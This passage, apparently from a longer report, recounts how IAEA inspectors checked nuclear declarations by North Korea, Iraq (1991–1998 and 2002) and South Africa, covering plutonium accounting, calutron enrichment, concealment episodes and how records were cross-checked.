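On 27 May Blix warned the Security Council that almost half the fuel was out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium*, he said the chance to select rods would be "lost within days". North Korea had told the agency that unloading would take two months, but with a new machine and crews working around the clock, it removed most of the core in about five weeks. By 2 June the agency had concluded it could no longer select the rods it needed.

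Measurements in the pond could still have given the total amount of plutonium in the rods, which Albright estimated at 25 kilograms, give or take 8. That total could not show whether the rods were the first core or the second. For a second core to contain about 33 kilograms, the high end of the estimate, the reactor would have had to run at 85 percent of full power from 1989 to 1994. Albright thought that implausible, but lower totals were consistent with either core.

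Former President Jimmy Carter's visit in June 1994 led to a freeze, which the United States and North Korea set out that autumn in the Agreed Framework. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor it but could not yet resolve their questions about the past. Carlson explains that North Korea had to let the agency verify its declaration only after a significant part of two promised power reactors was complete. The freeze collapsed at the end of 2002, before that point. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in 2003 reprocessed the unlabeled fuel rods from 1994, so inspectors could no longer examine even those.

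### The declaration and records of 2008

North Korea gave a second account during the six-party talks, which also included the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. On 8 May 2008 it gave a US delegation 18,822 pages of records, according to The Washington Times (2008). The Arms Control Association described them as daily logs, production notes and receipts from the 5-megawatt reactor and the reprocessing plant, going back to 1986. They were the kind of records inspectors had asked for in 1992. Sung Kim, the US envoy who collected them, said they appeared to be a complete set, but his experts had not yet translated them.

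Christian Today's *U.S. says North Korea documents date back to 1986* quotes the State Department as expecting North Korea's documents to cover "all three reprocessing campaigns". Northwest Asian Weekly's *North Korea hints at transparency* (2008) dates these campaigns to 1990, 2003 and 2005. If those dates are right, North Korea was still claiming only one campaign before 1992, and the documents did not account for the plutonium that seemed to date from 1989 and 1991.

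North Korea gave the declaration to China on 26 June. Kang (2011) points out in *Using the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method to Verify the DPRK's Plutonium-Production Declaration* that press reports of its contents conflict. The Washington Post reported that North Korea declared a stock of 37 kilograms of plutonium. Global Security Newswire reported 30.8 kilograms extracted from fuel, including 2 used in the October 2006 nuclear test. A country cannot hold more separated plutonium than it has extracted, so either one report is wrong or the larger figure includes something else, such as plutonium still in used fuel. The United States estimated total production at about 50 kilograms. The declaration did not cover nuclear weapons or uranium enrichment.

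In June 2008 the Washington Post reported fresh traces of highly enriched uranium on the papers themselves, according to Christian Today's *New doubts seen on N.Korean nuclear plan*. The Post relied on unnamed sources familiar with the intelligence, and the account gives no laboratory figures. The 5-megawatt reactor burns natural uranium, so the traces probably did not come from its fuel. Someone who worked at both the reactor and an enrichment site could have carried them onto the papers. Yongbyon's research reactor is a more innocent possibility, because Soviet-built reactors of that kind often used highly enriched fuel. The traces were a reason to ask about enrichment, but they had no bearing on how much plutonium North Korea had made.

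The Washington Times (2008) reported a week before the handover that the United States had also wanted samples of the reprocessing waste. These would have provided an independent check on the logs. But by the end of 2008 North Korea had withdrawn its offer to inspectors, and in April 2009 it ended all cooperation with the IAEA.

### What the graphite could still show

The reactor's graphite core still holds a record of its past. The graphite blocks slow neutrons down and stay in place when operators change the fuel. They also contain traces of boron. Neutrons steadily destroy boron-10 but leave boron-11 almost untouched, so the ratio between the two records how many neutrons have passed through a given spot since the reactor started. Neutrons also make the plutonium, so the ratio can be converted into the amount of plutonium produced.

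In the procedure Kang describes, inspectors drill small samples from many places in the core and measure the ratio of boron isotopes in each. A computer model converts each ratio into the amount of plutonium made in the nearby fuel, and a three-dimensional map fitted to these amounts gives the total for the core. In his trial with 200 simulated samples, the method estimated 42.84 kilograms of plutonium, 1.1 percent more than the 42.39 kilograms given by the full simulation. Both numbers came from computer models, but US scientists have also tested the method on real reactors at Hanford, where it gave accurate totals.

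For the North Korean reactor, de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt fitted a simple formula, in which R is the ratio of boron-11 to boron-10:

plutonium in kilograms = 31.96 × ln(R) − 44.97

Natural boron has a boron-11 to boron-10 ratio of about 4, which corresponds to roughly zero plutonium production. A simulation of the reactor's operation up to 2020 gives a ratio of 44.9 and a total of 77 kilograms of plutonium. Another 7 kilograms would raise the ratio to about 56, a difference any competent laboratory could measure. A 2 percent error in the ratio would change the total by less than a kilogram, though this leaves out errors in the reactor model. The method also assumes that North Korea never replaced the graphite.

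The harder problem is that graphite records only the total plutonium the reactor has made over its lifetime. To find out how much left the core in 1989, inspectors would have to subtract everything the reactor made afterward. In 1994 they would have had to subtract only the plutonium in the fuel then being unloaded. Since then the reactor has completed at least four more campaigns. The two researchers' estimates for the campaigns between 2003 and 2018 add up to about 50 kilograms, plus or minus 8, and that uncertainty is as large as the amount in dispute. The graphite could settle the question only if inspectors also had trustworthy records of the later campaigns, and it could never show when North Korea reprocessed the fuel.

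Nobody can take the samples at present. The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite images and open sources, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, reported in November 2026 that the reactor was probably still running, in its seventh irradiation cycle, according to Head Topics' *IAEA reports North Korea expands Yongbyon uranium enrichment plant* (2026). Each cycle adds to the total that inspectors would have to subtract.

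The missing amount now makes little difference to estimates of North Korea's arsenal. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt put the plutonium stock in 2020 at 40.4 kilograms if no fuel left the reactor in 1989, and at 45.7 kilograms if the whole core did. The gap between these figures is smaller than the uncertainty in either one, which is at least 8 kilograms.

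## Iraq 1991–1998: declarations rewritten after each discovery

A year before its dispute with North Korea, the IAEA received a false declaration from Iraq, where its inspectors had much stronger powers. Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969 and accepted ordinary inspections. But on 3 April 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War in February, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which gave Iraq fifteen days to declare all its nuclear-weapon-usable material and the related components and facilities. The IAEA would inspect at once and then remove, destroy or disable whatever the resolution banned. Economic sanctions would continue until Iraq complied.

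A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, which Iraq declared separately. UNSCOM could also name extra sites for the nuclear inspectors to visit. According to the Arms Control Association's inspection chronology, *Iraq*, the IAEA made much more progress on the nuclear program than UNSCOM did on the other programs.

### The declarations in order

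Thorne, a former member of the Action Team, the small IAEA group that ran the inspections, dates the early declarations in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992). The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) page *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* contains extracts from the agency's later reports. The main accounts of the final versions are the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) and *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), a defense by Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, the office that dealt with inspectors.

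| Date | What Iraq declared | What it left out | What led to the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April 1991 | No weapon-usable nuclear material | The whole secret program, and the highly enriched reactor fuel already under safeguards | No discovery; inspections had not begun |
| 27 April 1991 | The safeguarded material, 23 buildings at Tuwaitha, a uranium plant at Al Qaim | Every enrichment and weapons site, and most of its uranium | Photographs of enrichment equipment on trucks |
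| 7 July 1991, with additions on 14 and 28 July | Three enrichment methods, plutonium separation, nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium | Weapon design, and the true site of centrifuge development | Weapons documents found in Baghdad in September 1991 |
| May 1992 | A 72-page summary, to be read with papers already handed over | The plan to use safeguarded fuel in a weapon | Hussein Kamel's defection in August 1995 |
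| 1 March 1996 (draft FFCD) | An account of the program in six volumes and over 1,000 pages | Some achievements, which the IAEA thought Iraq had understated | Questioning from May to July 1996 |
| 7 September 1996 (final FFCD), with annexes until August 1997 | Over 1,600 pages, or about 2,000 with annexes | A summary of what the program had achieved, and a full account of the concealment | Further IAEA questions in 1997 |
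| 25 March 1998 | The 1996 text and its revisions, consolidated on a computer disk | The strategy behind the concealment | None before inspections ended in December 1998 |

In August 1991, the Security Council demanded a Full, Final and Complete Declaration (FFCD) from Iraq in resolution 707. Iraq considered the 1992 summary to be an FFCD, although it told the IAEA that the text did not stand alone.

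Thorne writes that in its declaration of 27 April, Iraq admitted to some nuclear material the IAEA had not known about. According to the IAEA report that FAS reproduces, Iraq listed only material it had already declared under safeguards. Either way, Iraq left out most of its uranium and the factories that processed it.

### Magnets on the move

The first inspection team reached Iraq in mid-May 1991 and quickly located most of the safeguarded fuel. Iraqi staff had taken the irradiated fuel out of Tuwaitha, the nuclear research center near Baghdad, at the height of the bombing and buried it in farmland. They readily showed inspectors the pits.

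Elsewhere at Tuwaitha the team found wrecked buildings with no equipment in them and signs of burned records. In some places, somebody had done more damage after the bombing and scattered debris from other buildings to cover traces of earlier work. At Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to have made transformers, the inspectors noticed a huge electrical supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, neither of which a transformer factory would have needed.

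They did not yet know what the electricity was for. The intelligence they had received before leaving pointed to centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate isotopes by weight. But soon after they left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha and taking them away. The IAEA also received information about an enrichment program based on electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS). Thorne does not identify the source, but press reports that summer credited an Iraqi engineer who had defected to US forces. Veterans of the electromagnetic program in the Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs, studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya. The discs were magnets, which explained the electrical supply.

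The second team, which arrived on 22 June, looked for the magnets. Iraqi soldiers kept it out of a military camp at Abu Ghraib where the equipment was known to be. The team got in three days later, after protests, but by then the camp was empty.

Three days later, inspectors learned that the equipment was at Falluja, and this time they arrived at the camp gate without notice. The guards refused them entry, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others caught up with it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, many with their loads only partly covered, while Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

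On 7 July, Iraq handed the third team a list of the equipment and its locations. Most of it was buried around the desert. Iraqi workers had tried to blow up some of the magnets, but the metal was too thick.

### How a calutron separates uranium

The machines that Iraq had hidden are called calutrons. A calutron heats a uranium compound, usually uranium tetrachloride, to a vapor and removes an electron from each uranium atom. A voltage V then accelerates the charged atoms, or ions, into a magnetic field of strength B, which bends their path into a circle of radius

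r = √(2mV/q) / B

where m is the mass of an ion and q its charge. The voltage, field and charge are the same for every ion, so the radius depends only on the square root of the mass. A uranium-238 ion is about 1.3 percent heavier than a uranium-235 ion, which makes its circle about 0.6 percent wider.

Iraq's larger machines, the R120 separators, had a beam radius of 1,200 millimeters. After half a circle, the ions are 2,400 millimeters from where they entered, and the two isotopes arrive about 15 millimeters apart. Each isotope has its own collector pocket, but the ions repel one another and the beam spreads, so some uranium-238 ends up in the uranium-235 pocket.

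A UN-circulated set of corrections to an inspection report gives the planned scale. The separator hall at Tarmiya had room for 70 of these machines in two rows. At full capacity they would have produced 102 kilograms of 12-percent-enriched uranium a year, containing about 12.2 kilograms of uranium-235. Iraq planned to enrich it further in smaller R60 separators. Even with no losses in that second stage, Tarmiya would have needed just over two years to produce one significant quantity, 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

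Calutrons are also dirty. According to Green Left's *Does Iraq have the bomb?*, an Australian newspaper article, only about 15 percent of the uranium reaches the collectors, and the rest coats the inside of the machine. Workers have to take the separators apart regularly and wash the parts. Iraq later listed two buildings at Tarmiya for this purpose, one to recover natural uranium from the large separators and one to recover enriched uranium from the small ones. This handling gives uranium dust many chances to escape.

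The dust has an unusual mixture of isotopes. A calutron raises the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 to about 12 percent in one pass and leaves strongly depleted uranium in the other pocket. The uranium on its walls is still natural. In a centrifuge plant, each machine enriches the uranium only slightly, so the plant contains uranium at many intermediate levels. Its operators also usually leave 0.2 or 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the waste, because extracting more costs too much. A sample with natural uranium, strongly depleted uranium and uranium enriched to around 12 percent, but little in between, suggests calutrons.

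Depleted uranium alone would have been weak evidence, since Iraq had also imported six tons of it. But Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that samples from the first inspection in May 1991 contained traces of an enrichment program. The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf was used to measuring nuclear material itself, and had to adapt or develop methods for dust and building materials from Iraq, according to Donohue and Zeisler (1992), who worked there. The traces showed that somebody had enriched uranium, but inspectors relied on photographs and intelligence to determine the scale of the program and where Iraq was hiding the equipment.

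Another trace was harder to interpret, because a particle's composition does not always show how it got there. After the seventh inspection, in October 1991, a report circulated by the United Nations described uranium enriched to 93 percent that had probably not come from Iraq's own enrichment program. Iraq denied having obtained or made uranium of this type. It did legally hold 93 percent fuel for one research reactor, Tammuz-2, so any investigation would first have had to rule out that fuel as the source.

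### What inspectors saw before the war

Before the war, IAEA inspectors had visited Tuwaitha twice a year. They checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site. The calutron research was in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which routine inspections did not cover. The production plants were at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat. Ash Sharqat was a backup site in the north, where Iraq had not yet installed any separators.

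A material balance at Tuwaitha could not have exposed the calutrons at Tarmiya either. Iraq fed them undeclared uranium, some imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and some extracted from its own phosphate ore. None of it had to pass through the safeguarded fuel store at Tuwaitha, so accounting for every fuel rod there would not have revealed it.

No one had given the inspectors a good reason to look elsewhere, either. Newspapers had speculated about a secret program for years, but the agency had no hard information, and national governments held the little that existed. Experts also tended to consider calutrons obsolete, because the United States had abandoned them after the 1940s for a cheaper process. Thorne thought the experts were wrong, because cost matters less to a government that wants a bomb, and because computers and particle accelerators had made the old method easier to use.

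Iraq also did undeclared work inside facilities the IAEA inspected, so the limits on access do not fully explain what inspectors missed. It irradiated undeclared material in the safeguarded IRT-5000 reactor and separated plutonium from it in three reprocessing campaigns, for a total of about 5 or 6 grams, far below a significant quantity. Iraq later acknowledged that it had used part of its safeguarded fuel-fabrication building to make uranium metal. When the IAEA Board debated the plutonium in 1991, Australia's representative said that the use of a safeguarded facility was a cause for special concern. Inspectors came every six months and checked declared fuel, so they could miss small quantities of other material brought in and removed between visits.

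### The papers in the parking lot

Iraq still denied working on a weapon. In its July declaration it also maintained that it had complied with the NPT, and it described Al Atheer, a new site south of Baghdad, as a center for materials production.

In September 1991, acting on intelligence, the sixth inspection team entered two buildings in central Baghdad and found the records of Petrochemical Project 3 (PC-3), the code name for much of the secret program. On 23 September Iraqi officials took most of the papers back by force and kept them for about six hours. They later said they had used the time to catalog the reports and remove those of Group 4, which worked on the weapon itself. On 24 September they stopped the team from leaving a parking lot with more documents, and the standoff lasted until 28 September.

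The papers the inspectors kept included a progress report on an implosion weapon, in which explosives squeeze a core of nuclear material until it can sustain a chain reaction. Iraqi scientists had made theoretical calculations of the implosion, begun work on detonators and firing systems, and started developing a polonium-beryllium initiator, the part that supplies the first neutrons. Organization charts and payrolls showed a large, well-funded staff. The IAEA judged that some of the papers proved beyond doubt that Iraq had built Al Atheer to develop and produce nuclear weapons.

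On 14 October Iraq acknowledged weapons research, and on 21 October it admitted that Al Atheer served the weapons program. Thorne noted that once senior officials had decided to give up a particular deception, Iraqi staff cooperated completely on that subject. They lent the inspectors a plasma cutter they had designed themselves to help cut up the magnets.

But Iraq still described the weapons work as a study of what a bomb would require. It also concealed that it had developed its centrifuges at Rashdiya, a site in Baghdad. It kept to this version for nearly four years.

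### Hussein Kamel and the crash program

On 8 August 1995 Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq could no longer control what he told inspectors. Within two weeks it handed over a large collection of documents from Haider House Farm and said Kamel had hidden them on his own initiative. Kamel returned to Iraq months later and was killed.

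In September 1995 Iraq first acknowledged that it had been trying to produce a nuclear device, not just studying how to make one. It also admitted that Al Qa Qaa, an explosives complex, had worked on the implosion system since 1987.

Iraqi officials also described a plan that inspectors had not known about. In August or September 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, its leaders ordered a crash program to build one weapon from the highly enriched fuel of the research reactors, all of which was under safeguards. The work would have had four main stages:

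- dissolve both the fresh and the irradiated fuel and recover the highly enriched uranium from it;
- enrich part of that uranium further in a specially built cascade of 50 centrifuges;
- convert the uranium to metal;
- assemble it with an implosion system, which Iraq was developing in parallel.

According to the IAEA, Iraq could have had enough uranium for one low-yield device by the end of 1991 if the project had succeeded. Iraqi scientists estimated that they could not have assembled the device before the end of 1992. Inspectors found no evidence of practical progress on the 50-centrifuge cascade. The bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991 ended the project by destroying the equipment for recovering the uranium.

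Inspectors found the fuel intact in May 1991, but Blix told the Security Council in October 1995 that respect for legal commitments was not the reason. Iraq's accounting for this fuel was accurate, and no measurement of the fuel would have revealed a plan to use it. To carry out the plan, Iraq would have had to finish between two inspections or stop the inspectors from coming.

The plan is also evidence that Iraq had not secretly enriched large amounts of uranium. A government with its own weapon-grade uranium would have had little reason to take apart fuel that the IAEA was counting. The agency reached the same conclusion. In January 1991, the calutron plants were still years from completion, and the centrifuge program was still testing single machines.

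### Testing a thousand-page history

By late 1995, the IAEA wanted a declaration that anyone could understand without supporting papers. The draft that Iraq delivered on 1 March 1996 was a history of a program that had employed thousands of people. Inspectors had to check it by finding specific factual claims that they could compare with other sources, since they could not verify a history by weighing something.

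The agency eventually held 1.5 million pages of documents, about nine kilometers of microfilm and nearly all of the 1,572 technical reports that PC-3 had issued. Iraq said that at most three reports, less than 0.2 percent, were missing. Their titles were known, and Iraqi authors supplied summaries from memory. Inspectors can tell when a report is missing from a catalogued series. The centrifuge project left a much less complete set of papers, and inspectors remained convinced that Iraq had more of them.

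The Iraqi team had to write much of the draft from memory because the IAEA had taken the originals. This made the draft a better test, since the team could not copy the documents that inspectors would check it against. It also meant that some contradictions were probably honest mistakes about events more than five years old.

Other contradictions were hard to excuse. Iraq had said that it had only calculated the efficiency of an advanced centrifuge, a long machine designed to spin above its first resonance speed, but the Haider House Farm papers included drawings that went well beyond this. In September 1995 Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had never tried to buy anything for the machine. A month later they admitted that they had sought the technology for making bellows, flexible parts that its rotor needs, and that a foreign consultant had given them three samples. To hold up, a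 false account of a machine has to agree with the drawings, the purchases and the parts.

Foreign suppliers provided evidence that Iraq could not alter. In May 1994, starting from public sources, the IAEA began looking for a machine Iraq had ordered in mid-1990 to wind carbon fiber into centrifuge rotors. Investigators found that it had left Switzerland in February 1991 and traveled through Singapore to Jordan, where it remained in November 1995.

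Inspectors sometimes learned more from interviewing scientists than from written questions. During an inspection in 1994, the year before Kamel's defection, Iraqi staff gave a seminar on their laser work. The speaker said that in 1981 the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission had told the laser section to work on separating isotopes by two methods. The IAEA called this the most significant event of the inspection.

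The inspectors also checked whether the dates in Iraq's account fit together. Iraq said it had improvised the crash program in late summer 1990, separately from its long-term plan. If Iraq had always meant to use the safeguarded fuel for a bomb in 1991, it would have needed a missile to carry it by about then. The missile in the long-term plan would not have been ready until 1993, and work on a quicker alternative, a modified Al Hussein missile, apparently began only in August or September 1990. The IAEA considered this consistent with Iraq's account, but the evidence was indirect because most of the dates came from Iraqi officials.

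Physical counts were slow because Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its equipment in 1991. A state can claim to have destroyed something it has hidden, so inspectors looked for the remains. In 1997 they asked Iraq to dig up the destruction pits it had been asked to fill in six years earlier. Iraq supplied a 62-page inventory of destroyed items. The IAEA's October 1997 report (United Nations, 1997) also describes searches at two sites south of Lake Tharthar.

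The uranium was easier to check. Iraq's final figures were 338 tons of imported yellowcake (uranium ore concentrate), 168 tons of its own, 27.5 tons of imported uranium dioxide and 6 tons of imported depleted uranium, or about 539 tons in all. Inspectors gathered the material in one place and continued measuring it until September 1996. Iraq said the inspectors had confirmed its inventory.

*Letter dated 3 December 1997 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1997) passed on notes from an IAEA briefing to the Security Council. The notes describe a long-standing Iraqi practice of estimating how much inspectors knew and telling them no more than that. Iraq could therefore learn from any specific question what it still needed to explain, so the IAEA asked a general one, about all significant offers of foreign help to its nuclear program.

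In 1996 Halim Al Hajjaj, vice-chairman of the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, said he kept a file of these offers and would hand it over soon. Over the following months the person in charge of the file was on vacation, on sick leave or otherwise unavailable. In July 1997 inspectors learned that the file had been destroyed, and nobody could say why. Iraq kept asking for specific cases. The agency eventually showed a minister one example, a letter in which Iraq's intelligence service, the Mukhabarat, called an offer valid and worth pursuing. The minister promised to look into it.

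### Iraq's complaint

The Iraqi team gave a very different account in September 1997. It said it had cooperated fully with 34 inspection teams, which had made 573 inspections and spent 5,057 working days in the country. It also said that it had answered every question, that the IAEA had removed the program's reports without leaving copies, and that no substantive issue remained.

Iraq complained mainly about timing. It delivered the final FFCD on 7 September 1996, and the IAEA sent its first comments more than four months later, on 13 January 1997. By 12 February the agency had raised 71 points. Iraq answered them in 30 pages two weeks later, but in April the agency told the Security Council that it was still evaluating the replies. Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate accused the agency of choosing its dates so that each six-monthly report would list something as pending. Iraq also pointed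 to a letter of 6 August 1997 in which the IAEA congratulated it on the latest amendments.

Iraq had some reason to suspect that no answer would be enough. In spring 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States opposed lifting sanctions automatically once Iraq had disarmed. The Arms Control Association considers this contrary to resolution 687 and says it removed Iraq's only incentive to cooperate. But the IAEA did not control American policy, and Blix had told an Iraqi minister in 1996 that the agency was being so thorough because the events of August 1995 had shaken its confidence in Iraq's statements.

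Iraq also claimed never to have had a concealment strategy, only improvised reactions. That is hard to reconcile with the convoy at Falluja, or with the documents and equipment Iraq kept until August 1995. In May 1997 its own officials told inspectors about a committee set up in June 1991, partly to minimize the effect of Iraq's NPT violation. When inspectors asked what the committee did, Jafar Dhia Jafar, the former head of the program, said he would need clearance from its chairman, Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz. Iraq then said the committee had never existed. The IAEA kept asking because such a committee might still have been directing concealment.

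### A coherent picture with some gaps

By October 1997 the IAEA had concluded that the evidence formed a "technically coherent picture" of the program. The amounts of uranium, the equipment, the purchases and the research reports were consistent with one another, and the agency saw no significant discrepancies between this picture and the final FFCD. It found no indication that Iraq had built a weapon, had made more than a few grams of weapon-usable material or could still produce a meaningful quantity of it. All the reactor fuel had left the country by February 1994.

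The coherence of Iraq's account was good evidence about the parts of the program that depended on one another. A large enrichment plant needs uranium, electricity, magnets or rotors, and trained staff, so an undeclared one would have left shortages elsewhere in the account. Coherence was weaker evidence about anything self-contained, and the IAEA said it could not exclude duplicate facilities or activities that did not fit the known program. In its 1998 report to member states, the IAEA called some uncertainty inevitable in a countrywide search for things that are easy to hide.

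It also thought it prudent to assume that Iraq had kept documents, sample components and perhaps some unenriched uranium. Its greatest worry was a purchase of ready-made weapon material from abroad, which would have let Iraq skip the large, visible enrichment stage. The unanswered question about foreign offers therefore still mattered.

One of the 1997 disputes did end. The IAEA had asked Iraq to add a summary of the program's theoretical and practical achievements. Iraq refused at first, arguing that any assessment of capabilities would be subjective and would start new arguments. It produced a summary in spring 1998, and the IAEA found it consistent with its own understanding of the program.

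Critics considered the remaining problems more serious. According to FAS, the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, argued in May 1998 that questions about weapon design, centrifuges, missing components and uranium stocks remained open. The IAEA replied to such concerns that further investigation of the past program had reached a "point of diminishing returns". It moved most of its resources to monitoring for a revival of the program, but did not end the investigation.

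On 5 August 1998 Iraq suspended cooperation with inspectors, a week after the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal to end the nuclear investigation. The last inspectors left on 16 December, hours before American and British air strikes began, and Iraq did not submit another full nuclear declaration until 2002.

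## South Africa 1991 and Iraq 2002: doubted declarations that largely held up

The contradictions in North Korea's declaration and in Iraq's early ones pointed to things those governments had not admitted. But an honest declaration can also look contradictory, especially if it covers a plant that ran for years before anyone expected inspectors. South Africa's initial report is an example.

South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, and its safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September. On 30 October it sent the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and facilities as of 30 September. The agency's General Conference, the annual meeting of its member states, had already asked the Director General to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. To do this, the agency had to reconstruct the history of two enrichment plants that had operated outside safeguards, one of which had made highly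 enriched uranium.

### The uranium-235 balance

The smaller plant, the Pilot Enrichment Plant near Pretoria, made highly enriched uranium from January 1978 to November 1989, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). Enrichment moves uranium-235 from one stream of material to another but neither creates nor destroys it, so over the plant's lifetime

uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in enriched product + uranium-235 in depleted uranium + losses

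When the inspectors did this sum, they reported an "apparent discrepancy" between the two sides. They reported another at the Semi-Commercial Enrichment Plant, which made low-enriched fuel for the Koeberg nuclear power station. The agency's public reports of 1992 and 1993 do not give either figure in kilograms, so outsiders cannot judge how large the discrepancies were.

The most likely cause was the depleted uranium. The head of the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), the state company that ran the plant, explained that more than 270 cylinders of it held far more uranium-235 than the highly enriched product did (Stumpf, 1995). The plant's managers considered the depleted uranium almost worthless, and nobody had mixed the contents of each cylinder evenly or analyzed them as accurately as safeguards require.

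An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. A plant might take in 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 700 kilograms of uranium-235, and make 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. That product contains 180 kilograms of uranium-235. The other 520 kilograms stay in 99.8 tonnes of depleted uranium, at an average concentration of 0.52 percent. If the operator's rough measurements put that average at 0.49 percent, the operator will record only 489 kilograms there, and 31 kilograms will seem to be missing. That is more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA counts as a significant quantity, although nobody has taken anything. An error in the other direction would produce a false surplus.

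### What the operating records could settle

Bookkeeping could not make the old measurements more accurate, so the inspectors needed evidence of the plant's output that did not depend on the depleted uranium. They looked for it in the operating records.

The AEC first offered the pilot plant's operating records, which the agency considered insufficient. It then added the accounting records of both plants, figures for all uranium flows, and the pilot plant's electricity consumption since 1980. Safeguards agreements require a state to keep records for only five years, but many of these went back to the mid-1970s. In PNNL's history, a former inspector recalls that this was lucky for both sides.

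Old records are useful only if their dates are genuine. The same inspector says the agency gave pieces of paper to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, which dated them independently and all got the right dates. To forge fifteen years of logbooks in 1991, a government would have needed paper of the right age as well as consistent numbers.

The inspectors checked records at random and studied in detail the periods when production had fluctuated. A plant's output depends on how many of its stages are running, for how long and on what feed. The records of feed, product, electricity and available stages were consistent with one another and with the declared production. The inspectors also analyzed many samples of the uranium.

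In September 1992 the agency reported no evidence that the inventory was incomplete, but the discrepancies remained. Team members returned four more times and examined many thousands of records, including those from shutdowns. The AEC also supplied technical reports on chemical losses specific to the plant's gas mixture and building materials. One large loss occurred in August 1979, when the uranium gas reacted with the hydrogen that carried it through the plant. Stumpf says the plant did not resume producing highly enriched uranium until July 1981.

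By September 1993 these explanations had substantially reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). The agency thought it "reasonable to conclude" that the balance was consistent with the feed. It also calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, given how it had run, and found this consistent with the declared amount. The second result is stronger because a diversion hidden by errors in the depleted uranium would still have required the plant to produce the missing material.

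The discrepancy at the larger plant was still open. The inspectors had given it lower priority because that plant made low-enriched uranium.

### The weapons program disclosed in 1993

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The country had completed six devices and left a seventh unfinished. All used the gun design, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Armscor, the state arms company that had made most of them, melted down the uranium and returned the last of it to the AEC on 6 September 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect.

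The initial report therefore included the uranium from the weapons, but not the fact that it had been in weapons. Stumpf argues that South Africa had no duty to disclose this, because the treaty's obligations apply only from the date of accession and the General Conference had asked only about material and facilities. He told the Institute for Science and International Security that the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. According to the institute, inspectors suspected a past weapons program soon after they arrived in 1991.

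Some of the answers that South African officials gave the inspectors were misleading. In 1992 the inspectors asked to visit Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert. They found a corrugated-metal building on a concrete floor, which officials said the air force used for storage and as a workshop. The agency correctly reported no evidence of nuclear testing there. South Africa had never tested a device at Vastrap, but it had dug two shafts for that purpose. Stumpf later disclosed that in 1987 workers had put up a corrugated-iron shed over one of the shafts. The inspectors had probably stood on top of it, in the same year that IAEA officials at Yongbyon saw no sign of a suspected basement.

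Officials also described Building 5000, an abandoned building at the AEC's main site, as a general-purpose critical facility. Scientists use such facilities to test how close an arrangement of nuclear material is to sustaining a chain reaction. The agency's 1993 account lists building a critical facility among the early steps of the weapons program, and Kelley (2020), a technical history of that program, covers the assembly in Building 5000.

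After the disclosure, the agency brought in nuclear weapons experts and traced the uranium through Armscor. It concluded from its audit that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had been returned. The experts compared the logbooks kept during each weapon's construction with the handwritten lists made during dismantling, and checked identification numbers on surviving parts. South Africa had finished destroying most of the design documents the day before de Klerk spoke. This removed evidence, but it also kept bomb designs from spreading, and the agency recommended destroying the sensitive drawings and parts that remained.

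The agency could not establish how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into experimental devices. Neither the AEC nor Armscor had recorded the amounts, because they regarded the uranium as ordinary metal. The agency saw no sign that substantial amounts were missing.

South Africa's 1991 declaration was probably complete for safeguards purposes, since it covered the nuclear material that existed when the agreement took effect. It was not a complete history, and the IAEA's 1992 statement that it had found no evidence of missing material did not mean that South Africa had told it everything relevant. Inspectors who did not know that uranium had been inside weapons could not ask whether all of it had been removed. The majority-rule government that replaced the apartheid government had little reason to protect its predecessor's secrets, and the National Security Archive, in an article excerpted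 by the History News Network, notes that no evidence of deception in the declaration has emerged since the transition.

### Iraq's declaration of December 2002

Iraq had a much worse record by the time it made its next full declaration. Inspectors had been away since December 1998, apart from annual checks on stored uranium. On 8 November 2002 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1441, which gave Iraq 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of all its weapons programs. The nuclear part reached Vienna on 8 December. Six of its seven volumes dealt with the program before 1991. In the seventh, which covered the years since, Iraq claimed to have used radioisotopes only for permitted purposes such as medicine.

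The IAEA's *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration" (CAFCD)* compared the first six volumes with the FFCD of 1998 and found clarifications but no change of substance. Iraq had added no documents on weapon design or centrifuges, the subjects on which the agency still wanted more. Agreement between two declarations by the same government proves little by itself, but inspectors had spent years checking the earlier one against documents, equipment and interviews. They could also compare the new declaration with their own monitoring for 1991 to 1998, but for the next four years they had only satellite images and whatever new inspections might find.

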